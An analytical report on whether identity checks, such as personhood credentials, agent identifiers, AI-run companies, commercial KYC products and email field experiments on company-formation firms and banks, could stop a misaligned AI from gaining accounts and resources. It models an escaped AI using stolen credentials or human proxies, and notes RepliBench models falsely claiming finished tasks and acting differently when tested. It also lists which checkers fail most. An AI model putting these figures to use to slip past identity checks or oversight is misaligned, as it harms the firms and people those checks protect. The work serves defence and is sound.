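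This check addresses the problem of scale well. If an honest issuer enrols only real people, an AI can't add invented ones to the issuer's list, so it needs a thousand people's credentials to open a thousand accounts on one website. It has to steal them, or persuade or pay the holders, and any of those people might tell someone.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that someone or something has access to k. Everything else depends on assumptions about what happened between enrolment and now.

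If Maria enrolled two years ago, a website receives the same valid proof today whether she is using her credential herself, has handed her phone to a friend, has sold the credential, or has lost control of it to malware. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this, and discuss making credentials expire or asking holders to authenticate again periodically. A face check on the phone would show that Maria was there at that moment. It wouldn't show who chose what to post afterwards, and the more often websites repeat it, the more it inconveniences everyone.

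They also suggest that people could use credentials to vouch for AI agents working on their behalf. This would be convenient, but it would make misuse harder to spot. If it is normal for software to present Maria's proof, a website can't treat the use of software as a sign of misuse.

A careless or corrupt issuer could enrol people who don't exist, and their proofs would still be mathematically valid. A website that accepts several issuers is only as safe as the laxest of them. The limit per person also rises, because someone enrolled with four issuers can open four accounts.

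The privacy protection also makes misuse harder to trace. An AI with the use of five people's credentials can have only five accounts on any one website, but it can have 500 across 100 websites, and nobody can see that the same five people are behind them. If one website catches an account and bans it, the pseudonym doesn't help the other 99 find related accounts. A bank that catches a false customer, by contrast, has a name and a photograph to give to the police. Of the four effects a check could have, a personhood credential is good at limiting scale on each service, but it leaves little evidence by design.

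Personhood credentials may still be the right choice for a discussion forum, since most of its users are not acting for a misaligned AI and there is no need to collect their passports. But these credentials are poorly suited to services where one account is enough to do harm. For example, one verified person renting 1,000 chips is more worrying than 1,000 verified people with one social media account each.

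### World ID and the European wallet

World ID is the best-known attempt to build something like this. World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises, checks that they are new to the system, and puts a credential on the person's phone. Its proofs work much like Maria's. By the time it launched in the US in spring 2025, World had reported about 12 million verified people, or about 0.15% of the world's population. Regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, had ordered it to stop collecting iris data. A website that required World ID at that scale would have turned away nearly all its honest users.

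The European Union's digital identity wallet will probably reach far more people, because EU law requires every member state to offer at least one by the end of 2026. Banks and certain other private firms must accept it about a year later. The wallet is closer to an official identity card on a phone. Its holder can prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing other personal details, and can use a pseudonym where a service doesn't need a legal name.

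A pseudonym alone doesn't limit someone to one account, so the EU wallet is not automatically a personhood credential as Adler and colleagues define the term. A government could build one on top of the wallet, since it already knows who its citizens are. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, classify the EU scheme as infrastructure for humans and find that it doesn't address AI agents. The scheme's benefit here would be indirect, because firms would have less excuse for weak checks if nearly every European adult could prove their identity cheaply.

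### Putting a label on the agent

Agent identifiers are attached to the software. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that there will inevitably be AIs that pay their own bills and answer to no owner. He wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number.

An agent that works for a person would carry an identifier that anyone dealing with it could trace to that person. An agent with no owner would have its own identifier. If an unowned agent committed crimes, firms could refuse to deal with it and freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could keep trading. Ball would still bar unowned agents from some activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

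He also wants to protect anonymous speech, because he thinks people can't speak freely without anonymity. He thinks people should be able to keep anonymous social media accounts, but not to rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA anonymously. A social media site could still ask for proof that a human created an account.

Requiring identification where an AI would acquire something dangerous seems sensible. But the AI could still send emails posing as an invented investor, and if it gets what it needs by persuading people, it mostly needs to be able to communicate with them.

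### Would a ban make things worse?

Ball opposes banning all unowned agents. He argues that a ban would deny them lawful work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse, while registration would give them something to lose.

The logic is reasonable for an agent that only aims to keep running. It will register if its lawful income, plus the value of being left alone, exceeds what it could make from crime after allowing for the risk of getting caught. But Ball's own forecast weakens the case, because he expects competition between agents to push the price of online gig work down to a subsistence level and crime to be among the more profitable alternatives. If honest work barely pays for the computers, the agent's main reason to register has to be the threat of the blacklist.

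A blacklist depends on a reliable identifier, which is hard to give software that can copy itself. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can run in many places at once, and that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. A blacklisted agent might therefore come back as a new one. Ball raises the possibility of attaching the identifier to the whole model family, so that crimes by one agent would count against every unowned agent built on the same model. That would be harder to escape, and he thinks it would give AIs that do AI research a reason to align their successors well. It would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and he concedes that the threshold would have to be much higher than one offence.

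The argument against a ban is weakest for the AIs that matter most here, those whose aims people would never accept. A ban takes a good option away from an AI whose aims are compatible with the law. An AI with unacceptable aims might behave lawfully for a while, but it would mainly gain money and time by doing so.

### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a more developed mechanism for the A-corp, a company run by AI and owned by humans. A public registry would hold the company's cryptographic keys and its owners' names. Whenever an AI acted for the company, it would sign the action with a matching private key, and the other party could check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. The AI in charge could also give its helpers limited permissions. For example, it could let one helper read emails but not spend money, and let another make purchases of up to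 $100.

"Thin" identity connects an action to a human owner, as KYC does. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as something with stable goals that the law can reward or punish. Arbel and colleagues let the company stand for the agent instead of trying to work out which of many AI copies is the real one. They argue that an AI in charge of valuable assets will be careful about sharing control with AIs that have other goals, because companies whose AIs share control carelessly will lose their money and disappear.

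They argue that an escaped AI that had copied its weights to an outside server would have no A-corp and so would be effectively unbanked. Sellers of computing power would prefer to deal with a registered company, because they could sue it if something went wrong. That preference is probably real for long contracts and credit, but it is much weaker for a seller who takes payment in advance and so has little to sue about.

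Like Maria's proof, the signature shows only who holds the key. This is deliberate in an A-corp, which is liable for whatever its key authorises. The human owner is a weaker safeguard. A misaligned AI could operate through an A-corp registered to a human proxy, who would usually risk losing only what is in the company, because the proposal makes limited liability the default. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already reach an owner's personal assets if a company has too little capital or is a front for fraud, and that legislators could make owners' liability stricter if experience showed the need.

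They also discuss the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. An A-corp might help such an AI accumulate resources. They answer that courts can see and seize resources held this way, and that other A-corps with a stake in the legal order would have reason to resist the AI. The first point is convincing if the authorities notice in time. The second is speculative because it relies on the other AIs not sharing the same fault.

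### Know your agent

Financial firms are already building something more modest. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced in September 2026 that they would work on a shared framework for recognising trusted AI agents across card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces, through an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convenes. Zhuoqun Bian, the president of another company in the Ant group, said a financial firm needs to know who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it.

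These three questions suit a shopping assistant, because if an agent buys the wrong sofa, the bank needs to know whether the agent's owner allowed the purchase. Complete answers to all three would expose an AI acting without authorisation, but the answers come from credentials, which record what someone approved earlier. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between what an agent is and what it will do. The same model can respond differently to the same input, and a malicious instruction can change an agent's behaviour while all its credentials stay valid.

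Current practice falls well short of even the simple version. In one survey, only 21.9% of organisations treated their AI agents as having separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When several agents use one key, the company can't easily tell which of them did something, let alone prove it to a bank. A review of ten technical standards, regulations and guidelines found that none covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. The biggest gap is in chains of delegation, where a person authorises an agent that authorises another agent.

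### Why registering willing agents does not reveal unwilling ones

Under all the agent schemes, an agent can leave off its label and present itself as a person, and better cryptography won't solve this. To refuse such an agent, a website needs some way to tell it from an unlabelled human.

Ball says that a working system would require human users to have unique identifiers too, whereas Arbel and colleagues say that under their system, people acting for themselves would face the same identification checks as today. But then an AI posing as a person would also face only those checks. A firm that doesn't make everyone prove what they are has to accept that some of its apparently human users will be software.

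Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. Agents may lie about having credentials, some firms will prefer not to ask, and accident victims never chose to deal with the agent. They propose eventually requiring agents to register and businesses to verify them, with penalties that might include joint liability for a business that failed to check. This would make firms try harder, but they still wouldn't know which apparently human customers to suspect.

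Registration helps if the firm has another way to detect software, such as the speed or pattern of an account's activity. Suppose a marketplace has 90,000 accounts run by people and 10,000 run by AI agents, of which 9,900 register and 100 do not. Its detector flags 90% of the agents and, by mistake, 1% of the people. The marketplace can skip the registered agents and run the detector only on the remaining accounts.

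| | Before registration | After registration |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled accounts run by agents | 10,000 | 100 |
| Agents flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| People flagged by mistake | 900 | 900 |
| Chance that a flagged account is an unwilling agent | 0.9% | 9.1% |

Registration makes each flag ten times as informative because honest agents no longer appear in the results, but it doesn't by itself detect agents unwilling to register. The marketplace would still wrongly flag ten people for every unwilling agent it caught, so it would need a fair way for those people to clear themselves. A personhood credential might work, as long as the unwilling agents hadn't borrowed any.

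### When the recruit asks the sponsor for proof

In each of these designs, a firm checks a customer, a user or an agent. But the people an AI would most need to deceive are often the workers it hires, and on the marketplace that Mehta and Deshkumar studied, the workers were the ones with identity badges. The same tools could let workers check who is hiring them.

Suppose the invented rich investor from earlier offers to fund Tom, a software developer they have never met, and Tom asks for a proof of personhood. His app sends a fresh request tied to this conversation, so an old proof won't work, and the investor's phone returns a valid answer.

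Tom now knows that whoever or whatever he is dealing with has access to a credential that an issuer gave to a real person. If he trusts the issuer, that rules out an AI without access to a human's credential. If the marketplace keeps a record for each pseudonym, he may also learn that this client has paid other workers and that the platform has not banned them.

He doesn't know the person's name, because the design hides it. He also can't tell whether the person is rich, owns the money, or writes the emails. The credential might belong to an assistant who believes they work for a reclusive millionaire they have never met.

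How much Tom should learn from an investor's response depends on how many honest investors could supply a proof. Suppose one in 20 unknown investors who write to developers is really an AI, and one in ten of those AIs has access to a credential. If 80% of honest investors can and will supply a proof, a valid one lowers the chance that Tom is dealing with an AI from 5% to about 0.7%, and a refusal raises it to about 19%. If only 10% of honest investors can and will supply one, the chance stays at 5% either way. World ID's coverage in 2025 was low enough that Tom could have learned almost nothing from a refusal.

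If Tom wants to know who is responsible, he would do better to ask for the legal name of the person or company that will sign the contract. He could then look the company up, contact it through details he found himself, and check whether the money comes from an account in the same name. The signer could still be a human proxy, and Tom would have no sure way to tell who was giving the instructions. But he would have a named person who had accepted legal obligations to him, and something to take to the police if he later became suspicious. An honest investor would lose little by agreeing, since any serious funder will have to sign something anyway.

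## Controlled tests of AI systems at identity checks

The worked example of an AI applying for accounts used a made-up number for p, the AI's chance of passing each check. Some researchers have gathered evidence about the real value by giving AI models a mock identity check, and others by testing commercial identity-checking products against fakes.

### The mock check in RepliBench

RepliBench (Black et al., UK AI Security Institute, 2025) tested seven leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families, in a sealed-off environment, with outside services simulated where possible. In one family, the agent had to pass a simple mock know-your-customer (KYC) check by producing a selfie and a matching photo of an identity document for a person who didn't exist.

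Every model failed the KYC task, often producing crude drawings of an identity card. The same models were good at using cloud companies' websites, renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Black and colleagues expected later models to do substantially better at the KYC task because better image generators came out after the tests. Image generation has improved a great deal since then, so these failures are no evidence that a current model would fail.

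Even at the time, a failure didn't always mean that a model lacked the skill. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, and some skipped steps that seemed unethical. A model that refuses to forge an identity card gets the same score as one that doesn't know how, but a misaligned AI might be willing to forge one.

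The scoring is more generous than a bank would be. RepliBench's main measure, pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when it faced their hardest versions. If attempts are independent, a model needs to succeed only 6.7% of the time to reach that mark, because

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

Ten attempts are reasonable for testing whether a model has a skill at all, but at a bank each failure might alert somebody. If each failure has a 5% chance of ending the operation, as in the earlier example, a model that succeeds in 6.7% of attempts has about a 59% chance of getting at least one account and a 0.5% chance of getting ten.

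The failures on the mock check are more informative than a pass would have been. A model that can't satisfy a simple mock system probably can't satisfy a good real one, but one that passed might still fail at a bank with better software, or lose the account later through the bank's monitoring, which the test doesn't cover. Field experiments would also be needed to find out whether firms apply the check at all.

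### Higher scores since then

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report shows that models had become much better at RepliBench. On 11 of the 20 task families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The top five models were better at obtaining computing power and money than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

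This doesn't show that the models had learned to pass the KYC task, because the Institute published no separate score for it. The task may not be among the 11, since the Institute's description of them doesn't mention obtaining money. The models could also have become good at obtaining money overall while failing this task.

The AI Security Institute thought that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could do so, or that it would try. But the Institute acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of test runs for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted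 differently.

Later evidence reviews add little. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighs two 2025 studies of autonomous replication. It rates one as weak evidence that models could replicate autonomously and the other, RepliBench, as weak evidence that they couldn't. Neither study had a model sustain itself through a realistic series of obstacles. The Hugging Face intrusion is a better guide to what current agents can do, but it involved no KYC check.

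### Documents and faces made with AI

By early 2025, people were already using AI to forge identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that FinCEN and the FBI issued alerts in 2024 about criminals who did this to commit bank and loan fraud. It also describes documented cases of AI-generated documents passing automated KYC checks, and a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide.

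It is unclear how much of the forgery business uses AI. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) concludes that underground sellers appear to rely mainly on older methods, and that generative AI plays a limited, auxiliary role. This is only mildly reassuring, because if forgers do well without AI, checks have to withstand good forgeries anyway, and the weakness of image generators provides little protection.

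Faked faces are hard for software to detect. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) compares people with automated detectors by the chance that they rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine example, so guessing would score 50%. People averaged 88%, while six detectors averaged between 48% and 72%. On a group of fakes made with state-of-the-art methods, people still scored 84%, but four of the six detectors did worse than guessing. These are academic detectors, and the weakest dates from 2018, so commercial products may well do better. Still, the gap is large enough that a bank should hesitate before replacing its human reviewers with software.

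### How often document checkers are wrong

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run some of the most detailed public tests of commercial products. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, it tested seven document checkers on genuine identity cards from Maryland and California and on fakes obtained through a partnership with a DHS investigations laboratory. A product's false-acceptance rate is the share of fakes it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of genuine cards it rejects.

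Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that six of the seven products missed the minimum standard on one or both rates. One product rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a fake was more likely to be accepted than a genuine card.

Two of the better products made opposite kinds of mistake. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives Incode's false-rejection rate as 0.6% and its false-acceptance rate as 13.79%. Microblink's were 3.15% and 0.88%. Suppose a bank has 100,000 honest applicants and another 1,000 with forged cards:

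| | Incode's rates | Microblink's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants rejected | 600 | 3,150 |
| Forged cards accepted | 138 | 9 |

At Microblink's rates, the bank's stricter check stops 129 more forgeries but turns away 2,550 more honest people, or about 20 for each extra forgery. If there were only 10 forged cards, it would turn away the same 2,550 people to stop about one more forgery. Misaligned AIs would presumably be much rarer among a bank's applicants than ordinary fraudsters, so a bank would adopt the stricter check only if the reduction in ordinary fraud justified it.

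A firm usually faces the same trade-off within a single product. The software scores each card, and if the firm raises the score needed to pass, the software rejects more fakes but also more genuine cards. To reduce both errors at once, the firm needs better software or better pictures.

If an AI had to rely on forgeries like the ones DHS used, its chance of getting an account would depend heavily on which document checker the bank used. If each failure had a 5% chance of ending the operation, the AI would have a 76% chance of getting one account at Incode's false-acceptance rate and a 15% chance at Microblink's. A checker as good as Microblink's could often prevent an AI from getting any account, as well as limit how many it gets. But if only one failure in 200 ended the operation, the 15% would rise to 64%. Laboratory tests can't measure how often a failure would end the operation, because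 that depends on the bank's staff.

The DHS error rates may also not apply to AI-generated fakes. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the department was expanding its tests to target these fakes explicitly.

### Liveness checks

Liveness products did somewhat better than document checkers. DHS tested six "active" systems, which ask the user to blink or move their head, for example, and 12 "passive" ones, which only analyse the picture. The table shows three of the strongest, with rates from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and its report on the winners.

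| Product | Fakes accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy (active) | 0% | 6% |

Most of the others were much less secure. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only Paravision's met the minimum standard for stopping fakes. Most of these companies seem to have put convenience first.

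Some fakes could still get through despite Identy's 0% result. If a product stops all 300 fakes in a test, its true false-acceptance rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, and software can make hundreds of attempts.

The gap between good and bad products was even wider in an earlier DHS round, with more than 1,200 attempts to fool liveness systems. Four of the 21 systems stopped every attempt. On one class of fakes, the median system was wrong 2% of the time and the worst 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A law that only required firms to use a liveness check would let them buy the worst one. If lawmakers want tighter checks to stop anyone, human or AI, they should set a maximum error rate and have an independent tester measure it.

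Measured error rates also depend on the conditions of the test. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set the systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with a staff member helping, seven of the nine kept false rejections below 3% on every phone. When volunteers took their own pictures by following instructions in an app, only four stayed below 3%, and in very dim light only one did. One system rejected almost no genuine users in office lighting but 66% of them in dim light on one of the phones.

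Howard and colleagues didn't measure how many fakes the systems accepted. But false rejections can also weaken security, because a firm that keeps losing honest customers because its check rejects them in poor lighting has a reason to loosen it.

### The stages combined

Face matching is the most reliable stage of a remote identity check. Ten of 16 products met DHS's minimum standards for it, and five met its stricter goals. But honest applicants also have to pass the document and liveness checks. If each of the three stages wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, and the errors are independent, about 14% will fail at least one stage.

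DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of products for the three stages of remote identity checks. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). SAIC is a contractor that sells testing services, so it has an interest in stressing how badly untested systems perform. The median also covers many combinations that no sensible firm would buy. In a General Services Administration study that SAIC cites, the median of five commercial systems accepted 85% of genuine users, with significant differences between demographic groups.

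A careful buyer could do much better. If a bank combined Microblink's document checker with Paravision's liveness check, and their errors were independent, the two would accept about 96% of honest applicants and about one in 6,700 applicants who used both a forged card and a faked face. These figures leave out the face match.

Those would be very bad odds for an AI working alone, even one that could apply hundreds of times. But a human proxy with a genuine card would still pass about 96% of the time.

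## Field experiments on the firms that do the checking

Document checks, however good, can't stop anyone at a firm that never asks for documents. To find out how often firms ask, three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, emailed thousands of them as would-be customers, in two experiments with firms that form companies and one with banks. They sent the emails before AI agents could do much, but a firm emailed by an AI would be in much the same position, because it too would have only a stranger's text to judge by.

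### Emails from 21 consultants

In the first round of the *Global Shell Games* experiment, in 2010–11, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 business consultants and emailed 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries under the consultants' names. Each consultant wanted a company that would lower their taxes, limit their liability and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm required. No official list of such firms exists, so the researchers found them through Google searches, which favour firms that want foreign customers to find them.

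FATF's standards require that authorities be able to find a company's beneficial owner. The researchers argued that, in practice, only the firm forming the company can collect proof of who that is, so they sorted the answers by what proof the firm wanted. A firm that required a certified copy of a photo ID, usually a passport, counted as compliant. A firm that would take an uncertified copy was partially compliant, and one that would form the company without any photo ID was non-compliant. The other two outcomes were a refusal and no reply.

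In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report results for a total of 7,146 emails. Of these, 4,365 got no reply and 747 got a refusal. Another 1,418 led to a request for ID, which had to be certified in about half of the cases. The remaining 616, which make up 22% of the replies but less than 9% of the emails, led to an offer of a company with no ID required. Together with the replies that asked only for uncertified ID, these offers make up 48% of replies.

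### How many emails it takes

The researchers summarise such results with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one non-compliant offer:

approaches / non-compliant offers = 7,146 / 616 ≈ 11.6

They published it as 11 in the 2022 paper and as 12 in an earlier summary that counted 7,466 emails. Since this is an average, some customers would be luckier than others. If a customer picked firms at random, the chance of at least one such offer after n emails would be

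1 − (1 − 0.086)ⁿ

which is about 51% after 8 emails, 90% after 26 and 99% after 50. Fifty emails would take a person an afternoon, but software could send them in a minute.

How lax US firms look compared with firms elsewhere depends heavily on whether one counts emails or replies. The 2022 paper reports that US firms answered only 660 of 2,996 emails, and 274 of those replies offered a company without ID. That is 42% of replies, against about 16% in the rest of the world. But it is only 9% of emails, or one offer for about every 11 emails, so a customer would have found it only slightly easier to get an anonymous company in the US than elsewhere.

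The share of emails shows that a misaligned AI would have to do very little work. The share of replies is a better measure of its risk of exposure, because a firm that ignores an email is unlikely to report it. If only replies count, the AI's chance of passing (p in the earlier worked example) is 22%. If one failure in 20 ended the operation, the AI would have an 85% chance of getting one company and a 20% chance of getting ten. If one failure in 200 did, those chances would be 98% and 84%. The second pair seems closer to the truth for 2010–11, when many countries, including the United States, didn't regulate company-formation firms at all.

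### Silence and offers

The Dodgy Shopping Count treats a firm's silence as a success for the rules, since the firm might be silent because it is careful. But most of the silent firms probably weren't screening anybody. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) describes a follow-up in which the researchers sent these firms a harmless message, asking little more than whether they were still in business and took international customers. Fewer than 5% replied.

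Some firms might also have asked for a passport later, just before forming the company. The consultants never found out, because they ended the correspondence once they knew what the firm required. In an earlier study, however, Sharman followed up with 45 firms through the final step, forming three companies in his own name, and none of the 45 changed its answer. That is reassuring about the method, although a sample of 45 can't rule out that as many as one firm in 15 would change its answer.

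### What made firms more careful

The researchers randomly assigned the emails to firms, so any large difference in how firms treated two kinds of email was probably due to the emails themselves. The low-risk consultants came from small rich countries with little corruption. Others came from West Africa or Central Asia and worked in government procurement, which should have suggested bribery. A third group were citizens of countries that people associate with terrorism, and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Findley, Nielson and Sharman give the Dodgy Shopping Count for each group in a summary for IFC Review.

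| Customer | Outside the US | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 11.5 | 9 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |

Firms did react to the apparent terrorist, but he would still have needed fewer than 20 emails on average. One firm offered to form his company anonymously for an extra $25. The possible corrupt official found it almost as easy as the low-risk consultant did. Fewer firms answered him, but those that did were less likely to ask for certified documents.

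This weakens the hope that firms will notice something odd about an AI. Regulators had published lists of warning signs for corruption, and the experiment used obvious ones. No such list exists for a misaligned AI, which would have no reason to present itself as a risky customer. The invented rich investor from the earlier example would look much like the low-risk consultant.

Findley and colleagues found that emails telling firms about the rules made them no more likely to comply, even when the emails mentioned penalties. The exception was in the United States, where saying that the tax authority, the IRS, enforced the identity rules raised the count from 9.5 to 13.2. Fewer firms asked for certified documents when they were offered extra money to break the rules.

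Ignorance of the international standards therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, even though a later survey found that about 70% of firms had not known of them. American firms may have taken the IRS more seriously because it could take action against them.

The emails about the rules are hard to interpret, though, because their message was mixed. In the part of the experiment that Allred and colleagues analyse, the customer cited the international standard but said he would still prefer not to identify himself. A careful firm might well stop replying to him. That seems to have happened in tax havens, where mentioning penalties cut the share of emails that led to a demand for certified ID from 40% to 24% and raised the share that got no reply from 35% to 45%. The researchers coded this as a fall in compliance, but the customer was no closer to getting a company.

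### Tax havens did better than rich countries

The result that surprised people most was that anonymous companies were harder to get in tax havens than in rich or developing countries. In tax havens such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands, a customer would have had to contact more than 25 firms to get one, compared with 12 in developing countries and between 8 and 10 in rich countries, depending on which of the researchers' summaries is used. Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens asked for certified ID in reply to 36.5% of emails, nearly three times the rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

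They attribute the gap to pressure on tax havens. Rich countries had threatened to blacklist the havens, many of which depend on fees from forming companies, so the havens made their firms follow the rules. Rich countries faced no comparable threat. Cost doesn't explain the gap, since firms in poor countries complied at least as well as those in rich ones.

In eight of the countries that received at least 25 emails, no firm offered a company without ID. Some of those results may be luck, because a country with an average rate of non-compliance would have about a 10% chance of a perfect score on 25 emails. But the gap between tax havens and rich countries is based on data from hundreds of firms, and it is the best evidence in these experiments that governments can get firms to check their customers if they want to.

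It is much weaker evidence that strict enforcement would stop a misaligned AI. Like the consultants, an AI could write to a firm in any country. Strict enforcement in Jersey protects people from companies formed in Jersey, but an AI that only needs a company somewhere can try another country.

### After a decade of stricter rules

Between the two rounds, FATF revised its standards in 2012, and Britain and the European Union began requiring companies to register their beneficial owners. The Panama Papers, a huge leak in 2016 from the company-formation firm Mossack Fonseca, embarrassed politicians around the world and helped put the firm out of business.

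The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. The first two columns are from the 2022 paper, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Outcome | 2010–11, share of emails | 2020–21, share of emails | 2010–11, share of replies | 2020–21, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% | – | – |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% | 27% | 37% |
| Certified ID required | 9.7% | 5.6% | 25% | 14% |
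| Uncertified ID required | 10.2% | 9.1% | 26% | 23% |
| No ID required | 8.7% | 10% | 22% | 26% |

The published shares for 2020–21 add up to slightly more than 100%, so the last column is approximate. The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10, so anonymous companies had become marginally easier to get. Findley and colleagues think this change may be too small to put much weight on, but they see no sign of improvement.

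Far fewer firms asked for certified ID in the second round, but more refused outright, which stops the customer just as well. In both rounds, a little under half of the replies offered a company without requiring certified ID. Perhaps some of the careful firms decided that unknown foreign customers weren't worth the trouble, while the careless ones carried on as before.

The two rounds also used different lists of firms, because the researchers searched harder the second time and some firms had closed while others had opened. Nobody knows how much this affected the results. The researchers randomised the emails but not the laws, and they had no control group of countries that left their laws alone, so they can't rule out that things would have become worse without the reforms.

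The new registers could have helped without affecting the results, because a firm that entered an owner's name on a register without asking for a passport would still have counted as non-compliant. The registers also don't verify what people tell them, and the British one had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Findley and colleagues leave open whether this lack of verification or their own coding explains why the registers had no measured effect.

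### Laws on paper and firms in practice

The 2022 paper compares rules with behaviour more directly, using a dataset of financial-secrecy and AML laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. The dataset gives each jurisdiction one score per year, based on factors such as customer checks, banking secrecy and registration of owners. By 2015 even the worst jurisdictions scored better than most of the best had in 1990.

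Firms in places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to behave better in the first round. The legal score accounts for about 17% of the variation in compliance between jurisdictions, which Findley and colleagues call relatively strong. Other factors, including whether anyone enforces the law, account for the rest. The United States was the most important outlier, as its firms behaved much worse than its laws would suggest.

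FATF's own inspections were an even poorer guide to what firms did. When Allred and colleagues compared FATF's country ratings with firms' compliance, ratings on the rule about beneficial owners explained less than 4% of the variation, and ratings on two related rules explained almost none.

Haberly, Shipley and Barrington (2023), in *Corruption, Shell Companies and Financial Secrecy*, found that the gap between law and practice was largest in OECD countries and smallest in places that the OECD had publicly listed as uncooperative in 2000. This fits the idea that outside pressure works. However, Haberly and colleagues warn against assuming that the pattern still holds, because the data on firms' behaviour come from 2010–11.

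The second round should have been a better test of whether changing the law changes behaviour, since many countries reformed their ownership rules in 2012 and 2013. But the 2022 paper uses a version of the legal dataset that ends in 2015, five years before the second round began, so it could not match each country's later reforms to its firms' behaviour. Haberly and colleagues use a version that covers later years, but they also compare the laws only with the first round.

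Officials have complained about the same disconnect. The 2022 paper quotes David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, as saying in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate" and too often became a box-ticking exercise. If he is right, a law requiring another document may mainly lead to more box-ticking.

### Asking banks for an account

A company is of limited use to an AI that can't open a bank account for it. Banks face far heavier fines than company-formation firms, which might make them more careful. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in *Banking bad?* by asking the world's internationally connected banks for corporate accounts.

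This time the customers were real, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, according to an early draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021). The researchers formed companies in several countries, with one of the researchers as the owner, and research assistants emailed banks on the companies' behalf under their own names. The emails truthfully described the company's consulting work and asked what documents the bank would need, but did not say that they were part of a study.

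The researchers sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and got 3,532 replies, or 22.7%. As with the company-formation firms, most of the silence was not due to vigilance. About 75% of the banks had also ignored a harmless question sent before the experiment. When the researchers tried to phone 95 of the silent banks, more than three quarters were unreachable.

Some companies came from Australia or New Zealand, others from places that banks should associate with tax evasion, corruption or terrorism. Some emails added a sentence about the rules, or said the owner would not reveal his identity. The researchers also varied the company's stated revenue between $500,000 and $30 million.

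More banks did refuse, and fewer offered an account on any terms, when the company came from Pakistan, which the researchers used to represent terrorism risk, or when the owner insisted on secrecy. Otherwise the differences were small, and the company's revenue made no significant difference. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be much more sensitive to risk. In the abstract of the published article, Findley, Nielson and Sharman call banks "moderately responsive to risk" but say that the effects are small.

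Their preferred explanation is that banks follow routines. An employee takes every company that applies through the same standard steps, then accepts it or turns it away. AML rules require employees to look harder at risky customers, but the banks that reacted to risk mostly just refused them.

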